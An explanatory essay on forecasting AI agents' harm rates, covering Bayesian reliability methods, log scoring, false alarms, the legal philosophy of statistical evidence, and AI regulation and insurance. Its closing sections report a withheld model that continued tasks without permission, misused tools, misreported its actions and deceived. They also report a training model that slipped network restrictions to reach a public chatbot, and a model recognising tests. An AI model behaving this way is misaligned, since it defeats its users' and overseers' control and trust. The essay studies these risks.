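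The average and the record are the same in every row, yet the estimates differ more than tenfold. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues recommend reporting such a range instead of choosing one row (*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, 2025). They start from a set of plausible assumptions and calculate the results under all of them. They also pool evidence between related tasks, so that a model's record in one programming language informs the forecast for another. However, their method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, and they say that agents with memory or tools need a different statistical model.

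Even a well-estimated K can be wrong for a particular client. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (2026) points out that the standard method uses one K for everybody and treats old claims like new ones, so it gives too little weight to a client's history when that history predicts the future well, and too much when it doesn't. An agent that has kept the same model weights for a year should have a smaller K than one whose developer retrains it every month. Experienced actuaries often correct for both problems by hand, calculating K separately for different kinds of client and giving older years less weight.

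### Counting reputation twice

A developer's reputation often comes partly from the same incidents as the agent's record. Suppose that the bank's one unauthorised payment made the news, and that people who had thought the developer average now think it poor. The figures for the poor developer (a = 2, b = 0.25) are exactly the class figures with one event added. If the bank starts from the new reputation and then adds its own record, it counts the same payment twice:

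(1 + 1 + 1) / (0.25 + 0.75) = 3.0

The correct estimate is 2.0, so double counting has raised the estimate by half. The news also added an event but not the tasks the agent had completed safely.

The bank can avoid this by asking what it would have thought of the developer before the incident. It would do better to calculate the developer's rate from earlier systems, leaving out the agent in question. The AI Safety Index draws on benchmark results, so a forecaster who adjusts for both a company's grade and its benchmark scores also uses some of the same evidence twice. The simulated insurer could make this mistake if one vendor caused most of an industry's recent losses, because those losses could raise both the industry average and that vendor's multiplier.

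### Harms that have never happened

Suppose the bank's worst fear is an unauthorised payment above $1 million, and no agent of this kind has ever made one. The gamma-Poisson estimate is then a / (b + exposure). Nobody has data from which to set a, and for a given b, multiplying a by ten also multiplies the estimate by ten.

Conservative Bayesian inference reduces how much the forecaster has to guess. The forecaster states only a limited belief that the evidence can support, such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million tasks." Infinitely many sets of starting probabilities fit that belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least reassuring answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with introducing the method, and Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito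 Salako and others have developed it for driverless cars.

Suppose that the bank wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. After a clean record, the worst case puts the 90% exactly at 1 in 10 million, which is as bad as the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% at 1 in 100,000, where an unacceptable agent is hardest to distinguish from a good one. The bank's confidence is then at least

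θ(1 − g)^n / (θ(1 − g)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n)

where θ is the starting belief (0.9), g is the rate in that belief, p is the limit that the bank wants to rule out, and n is the number of clean tasks. It needs about 75,000 clean tasks. If its starting belief were 50%, it would need about 297,000, and at 10% about 519,000. The rule of three requires 300,000 whatever the bank believes, though it expresses a different kind of confidence.

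Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Their method requires 69 million miles without a death if the assessor is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor is only 10% sure. RAND's figure is 275 million.

The class and the developer affect the estimate through that starting belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking what share of similar systems that passed similar checks proved free of dangerous faults after long use. This is easiest for a simple safety system that engineers can verify, such as one that stops a car. The bank might reach 90% because ordinary banking software blocks large payments, but it would struggle to justify 90% from knowledge of language models alone. Testing also cannot support a claim stricter than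 the starting belief, so a bank whose belief concerns 1 in 10 million can never use this method to claim 1 in 100 million, however long the record.

The method requires relatively few miles when a clean record follows strong prior evidence, but many more after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, after one death, it takes 3.9 billion miles to support a death rate below 4.12 per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. Updating the car can also add to the miles required. Suppose an old version has driven the required 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the whole record carries over. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million clean miles of its own, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The second figure is higher than the old version's requirement because the strong starting belief applied only to the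 old version.

The worst case depends on the question. If the bank asks for the highest average rate consistent with its belief and 75,000 clean tasks, the worst case moves the doubtful 10% from 1 to about 1.4 per 100,000, and the answer is about one catastrophe in 1.6 million tasks. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst case from a different question makes the result too optimistic.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to correlated tests and finds that a very long run of tests without failures can eventually lower confidence. This is because such a run could also mean that the tests kept repeating one another, in which case most of them would add no new evidence.

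The same reasoning can guide a gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes Bishop and colleagues' work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which early use is limited and each clean stage supports a stronger forecast for the next. With the bank's 90% belief, the chance that the agent fails its first task is at most 10%. After 1,000 clean tasks, the chance that the next 1,000 will also be clean is at least 97%, compared with 50% under Littlewood and Strigini's flat prior. The bank could therefore have an employee approve every payment in the first 1,000 tasks, then double the number of tasks at each stage, provided that the agent's weights stay the same and its good conduct doesn't depend on being watched.

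## Checking the forecast and deciding what to do with it

The firm should write down its forecast, with the definitions it depends on, before the agent starts work. If the firm later revises the forecast, it should add the new figure and keep the old one.

The firm's combined estimate was 0.27 harm events per 1,000 tasks, which gives a 24% chance of at least one in the next 1,000. The firm should also record baseline forecasts that take almost no effort. Using the rate for comparable agents gives 26%, and using the rate for the developer's earlier agents gives 70%. If the combined estimate isn't more accurate than these baselines over many cases, the extra work was wasted. OpenAI's deployment simulations, for instance, looked much less impressive when compared with the predecessor's rate than they did alone.

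### Scoring a forecast of rare harm

The log score is a standard way to compare such forecasts:

score = ln(probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

A perfect score is 0, and worse forecasts have more negative scores. The firm's three forecasts would score as follows:

| Forecast | Chance of a harm event | Score if none occurs | Score if at least one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimate | 24% | −0.27 | −1.44 |
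| Comparable agents | 26% | −0.30 | −1.35 |
| Developer's earlier agents | 70% | −1.20 | −0.36 |

A single year can't show which method is best, because the ranking depends on one outcome. The forecaster has to add up each method's scores over many agents or periods and compare the totals.

Forecasters maximize their expected log score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes that the chance of harm is 4% can expect an average score of −0.168 by reporting 4%. Reporting 1% to please the vendor would lower that to −0.194, and reporting 10% to be cautious would lower it to −0.193.

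The log score also distinguishes between small probabilities, which matters for rare harms. The Brier score, a common alternative, squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a disaster occurs, forecasts of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 get Brier penalties of 0.98 and 1.00, although the second forecast was far more wrong. Their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecast of zero would get a log score of minus infinity, so nobody should forecast zero.

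### Why a clean year proves little

Suppose one forecaster gives an agent a 1% chance of causing serious harm within a year and another gives it 10%. The year passes without serious harm. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 99% probability and the second gave it 90%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now be 52% sure that the first is right.

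At that rate, it would take 32 clean years, or 32 independent agents with one clean year each, to favour the optimist by 20 to 1. A single incident would favour the pessimist by 10 to 1, cancelling the evidence from about 24 clean years. One clean year is therefore very weak evidence for a vendor's claim that its critics were wrong, because most of the critics also thought a clean year was likely.

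The decision can also remove the evidence that would have tested the forecast. If the firm turns an agent away because it looks dangerous, it never finds out whether the agent would have done harm. If it adds an approval step, a year without harm doesn't test the forecast, because the step may have blocked harmful attempts. The firm should therefore forecast attempts as well as harm, and check them against the approval log. An insurer with many clients could randomly choose a few agents that failed its screening, let them work with very low payment limits, and count what they do.

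### False alarms

Suppose an insurer screens 1,000 agents, 10 of which will cause serious harm within the year. Its test catches 80% of the harmful agents and clears 90% of the rest, so it flags 8 harmful agents and 99 harmless ones. Only about 7.5% of the 107 flagged agents will cause serious harm, compared with about 0.2% of the 893 that pass (2 agents).

The log score shows how much depends on interpreting the test correctly:

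| How the insurer interprets the test | Forecast if flagged | Forecast if cleared | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1% | 1% | −56.0 |
| Allows for the base rate | 7.5% | 0.2% | −42.6 |
| Thinks a flag means an 80% chance of harm | 80% | 0.2% | −175.3 |

The insurer in the last row would have done much better without the test. Its discrimination is as good as that of the insurer in the row above, since both rank a harmful agent above a harmless one 85% of the time (counting ties as half). Its only problem is poor calibration, which a check of the flagged group would reveal within a year, because a forecast of 80% implies about 86 harmful agents and only 8 would turn up.

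A 7.5% chance of serious harm may still justify restricting an agent. If the harm would cost $1 million and a $50,000 restriction would prevent it, restriction makes sense whenever the chance of harm is above 5%. Restricting no agents would cost $10 million in harm, and restricting all of them would cost $50 million. Restricting only the flagged agents would cost $5.35 million, plus $2 million in harm from the two harmful agents that the test missed, for a total of $7.35 million.

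A second test of the flagged agents would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, it would flag about 16 of the 107 agents, and 39% of those would be harmful. The total cost would fall to about $4.4 million, excluding the cost of the second test, but the number of harmful agents missed would rise from 2 to between 3 and 4. The benefit would be much smaller if both tests relied on the same grader or if the model recognised them in the same way.

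The insurer's policy saves money overall, but it restricts 99 agents that would have done no serious harm. Their developers could reasonably ask why these agents should be restricted because of what other agents do. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about a similar complaint from defendants.

### Individualised evidence

In *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986) imagines that a Mrs Smith swerves to avoid a weaving taxi, crashes and breaks both legs. She couldn't see the taxi's colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town that night. A civil court needs only to find that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and the probability is 60%. Yet most people are uncomfortable with making the company pay.

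The discomfort remains even when the probability is higher. In another of Thomson's cases, two men independently shoot at a third, one with 95 pellets and the other with 5. A single pellet kills him. There is a 95% chance it came from the first man's gun, but convicting him of murder on that basis still seems wrong.

Thomson suspects that people find the evidence in these cases inadequate because it lacks a causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness thought the cab looked red, the cab's being red would explain that belief. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red cab four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the traffic does not explain the accident. A jury that relied on it would be right only by luck, and Thomson sympathises with the view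 that it is unjust to impose liability on that basis.

The same distinction applies after an AI agent does harm. Suppose $1 million is missing, and six of the ten agents with access came from one developer. That proportion is a poor reason to make that developer cover the loss. A log showing which agent paid out the money would be individualised evidence.

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replied that individualised evidence depends on generalisations too. Liu and Liang (2020) illustrate his point with someone who calls another person "sweetie". We infer that the two are a couple only because people who talk that way usually are. In Schauer's words, what looks like individual analysis "is simply an aggregate of stereotypes." According to a review of his book, *profiles probabilities and stereotypes*, he supports relying on sound generalisations because they are often as accurate as individual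 assessments, cost less, and lead to decisions that people widely see as more uniform and fair.

Thomson was willing to accept that all evidence is statistical. For example, we trust a witness's report of a red cab less if other colours often look red to him. She also thought that statistics could be individualised. If a company's workforce differs greatly in racial composition from the local population, the figures suggest that it intends to discriminate, which would also explain why it rejected a particular applicant. She objected to numbers with no causal link to the case. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) also accepts that all evidence relies on generalisations, but goes further than Thomson by denying that profiling is evidence of guilt at all.

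It would be a mistake to extend that denial to forecasting.

 

Guilt concerns a past act, but a forecaster wants to know how often something will happen, and group frequencies clearly help with that. *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (2021) points out that in real litigation people start with a particular act and look for who was responsible, while in the philosophers' examples they start with a defendant and ask whether he did something. A buyer assessing an agent is closer to the philosophers' examples, because no harm has occurred yet.

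### Reference classes in court

The reference class problem reached American courts in the case of Charles Shonubi, whom police arrested at John F. Kennedy Airport in December 1991. He had swallowed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin (Colyvan, Regan and Ferson, 2001, *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*). Considerable evidence suggested that he had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total quantity he had smuggled.

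The judge multiplied 427.4 grams by eight trips and sentenced Shonubi for 3,419.2 grams. An appeals court wanted specific evidence of what he had carried on the earlier trips. Prosecutors then offered statistics on other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, and the appeals court rejected those too.

Colyvan and colleagues sided with the appeals court. They stressed that it is hard to justify choosing one reference class over another, and that other smugglers' behaviour is only weakly connected with Shonubi's own choices. Shonubi also belonged to the classes of all balloon smugglers and all smugglers on that route, which might have given different totals.

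Their title suggests that a court using such statistics punishes people for belonging to a group. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, reject that description. They argue that a court punishes the defendant for the crime, whatever evidence it uses, and that defendants have an interest in procedures that make few mistakes. This answers the objection about group membership, but it doesn't tell the court which reference class to use.

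### The incentive argument

Enoch and colleagues offer a different reason to distrust group evidence. Someone holding a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning doesn't know from the odds alone that it has lost, even if it has. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million. The difference is that the newspaper would probably have printed other numbers if the ticket had won, whereas the odds would have been the same. Enoch and colleagues call a belief sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false.

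A firm can check its own decisions this way by asking whether it would have rejected the agent even if the agent were safe. It would have if it rejects every agent from a certain country, but probably not if it rejects agents that fail a good test.

But Enoch and colleagues don't think that sensitivity matters to the law for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their children, one with better grounds for its verdicts and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They argue that choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) expresses similar doubt that considerations other than accuracy lead straightforwardly to excluding statistics.

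They think the important question is how evidence affects people's behaviour before they come to court, adapting an argument that the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico made about character evidence. If 98% of the people in a stadium have no ticket and courts convict on that figure, a spectator named John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no reason to pay for one. If courts rely instead on evidence about what John himself did, he still has a reason to pay.

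Enoch and colleagues acknowledge limits to this argument. A bus company has incentives about precautions, drivers' hours and how many buses to run, and the effect of statistics on those decisions has to be worked out case by case. Using people's records against them gives them a reason to avoid a first offence, but once they have a bad record, they have less reason to avoid another offence. The argument also has little force where relying on statistics raises no suspicion, which Enoch and colleagues think may be true of some precautions against harm.

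Others dispute which property of evidence should matter in law. Michael Pardo argued for safety, which roughly means that the belief could not easily have been false. In *Sensitivity, safety, and the law*, Enoch and Spectre (2019) defended their account and repeated their doubts about letting the theory of knowledge determine legal policy.

### Which arguments apply to developers

Some of these objections depend on the judged party being a person. One is based on the distinction Di Bello and O'Neil draw in *Profile Evidence* between profiles that people fit because of their choices, such as having committed an earlier burglary, and profiles such as ethnicity or a bad environment. Objections based on blame, or on respect for someone's capacity to act differently from the group, also depend on this. An AI agent that loses access to a payment system isn't being blamed, and on ordinary assumptions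 nobody has wronged it. The people who built it can still have a complaint, especially if it lost access because of their nationality.

Thomson's argument applies to companies, since Red Cab is one, but only when someone imposes liability for a past act. It therefore counts against fining a developer for a particular loss on the grounds that its agents are common or its reputation is poor. But it gives a buyer no reason to choose a riskier agent, because declining to buy is not a penalty and no developer is entitled to the sale.

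The reference class problem applies to people, companies and software. A regulator that restricts a model because of its class should be able to explain why it chose that class and whether a similar class would have led to a different decision.

The incentive argument applies especially well to AI developers, because companies weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a restriction would cost a developer $10 million, and $2 million of safety work would cut its chance of being restricted from 60% to 10%. The work would reduce the developer's expected loss by $5 million. If regulators judged the developer by its country, the chance would stay at 60% and the work wouldn't reduce that loss at all. Judging a developer by its own earlier models preserves more of the incentive, but a developer with a bad record needs a way to recover. Regulators could provide one by lifting restrictions from any model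 that passes tests under the conditions in which its predecessors failed.

### Laws and insurance that rely on the class

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers estimate this with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10^24, just below the line, and with 17 trillion tokens it would be just above. A model above the line brings its developer extra duties, including testing for serious risks and reporting serious incidents.

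This is class evidence, and the class is defined by a rough proxy for capability. A regulator can apply it before a model has any record, but it can miss a smaller model that has learned from a larger one's output, or a modest model with dangerous permissions. It can also burden the developer of a large model that behaves well. The Act reduces both errors by letting developers contest the presumption and letting the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

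California's law on frontier models covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a similar revenue threshold. Revenue indicates who can afford compliance, and to some extent who can build the most capable models, but it is poor evidence of how a model behaves. The main risk is missing a small developer with weak safeguards. Applying the duties to a low-risk developer does less harm, because they mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, not to withhold models.

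Duties to report incidents rely on the conduct record. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the July attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold for reporting. A regulator that hears about only the most serious incidents will receive too few reports to estimate a rate, and a developer with many near misses will appear to have a clean record. Reports would be more useful to forecasters if they covered less serious events and stated the exposure.

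Some insurers have responded to the lack of data by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion treats a whole class alike because the insurer can't price its members individually. It may deny cover to many safe customers, and it removes the discount that might have rewarded careful ones. An insurer might exclude AI even if it knew that the average agent was safe, because a shared fault could produce a thousand claims on the same day.

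### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It based the decision on tests of the model itself. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued tasks without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. OpenAI therefore used the previous model as a baseline, as a forecaster should.

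GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to stop before finishing a difficult task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between pushing through obstacles and staying within authorised limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company planned to investigate the cause of the decline.

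Evidence about the particular model and the particular fault is better than a compute threshold or a revenue figure, but it can still produce a false alarm. OpenAI's models have behaved worse in at least one test of whether they respect warnings than in comparable real use, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have done better with customers than in the laboratory. OpenAI didn't release it, so nobody will find out. Jain's explanation was that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but without a published failure rate or threshold, outsiders can't judge how close the decision was.

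The decision is also evidence about the developer. OpenAI gave up a launch during intense competition with Anthropic, and a sacrifice like that is more informative than a written promise. But OpenAI was under scrutiny for the July attack at the time, and one decision is a small sample.

A separate incident that month counts toward OpenAI's record but not GPT-6.1 Astra's, because it involved a different model. On 20 September that model, which was supposed to be offline during training, found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. This response was much better than in July, when OpenAI hadn't run its monitoring software on the tests at all, though a capable agent can do a lot in two and a half hours. After the September incident, OpenAI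 paused training and other work with its most capable models.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the new model was more efficient and that the documents and spreadsheets it produced followed users' directions more closely.

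The risk in forecasting GPT-6.2 Astra's conduct is missing a danger rather than raising a false alarm. Its low cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests is encouraging, but cheating on a task is a different fault from exceeding one's authority, and any good score is less reassuring because the model shows signs of recognising tests. Cutting off internet access during training makes an escape less likely to succeed, but it doesn't show that the model attempts fewer unauthorised actions. Customers who connect it to the internet and to their own accounts need to know how often it attempts such actions.
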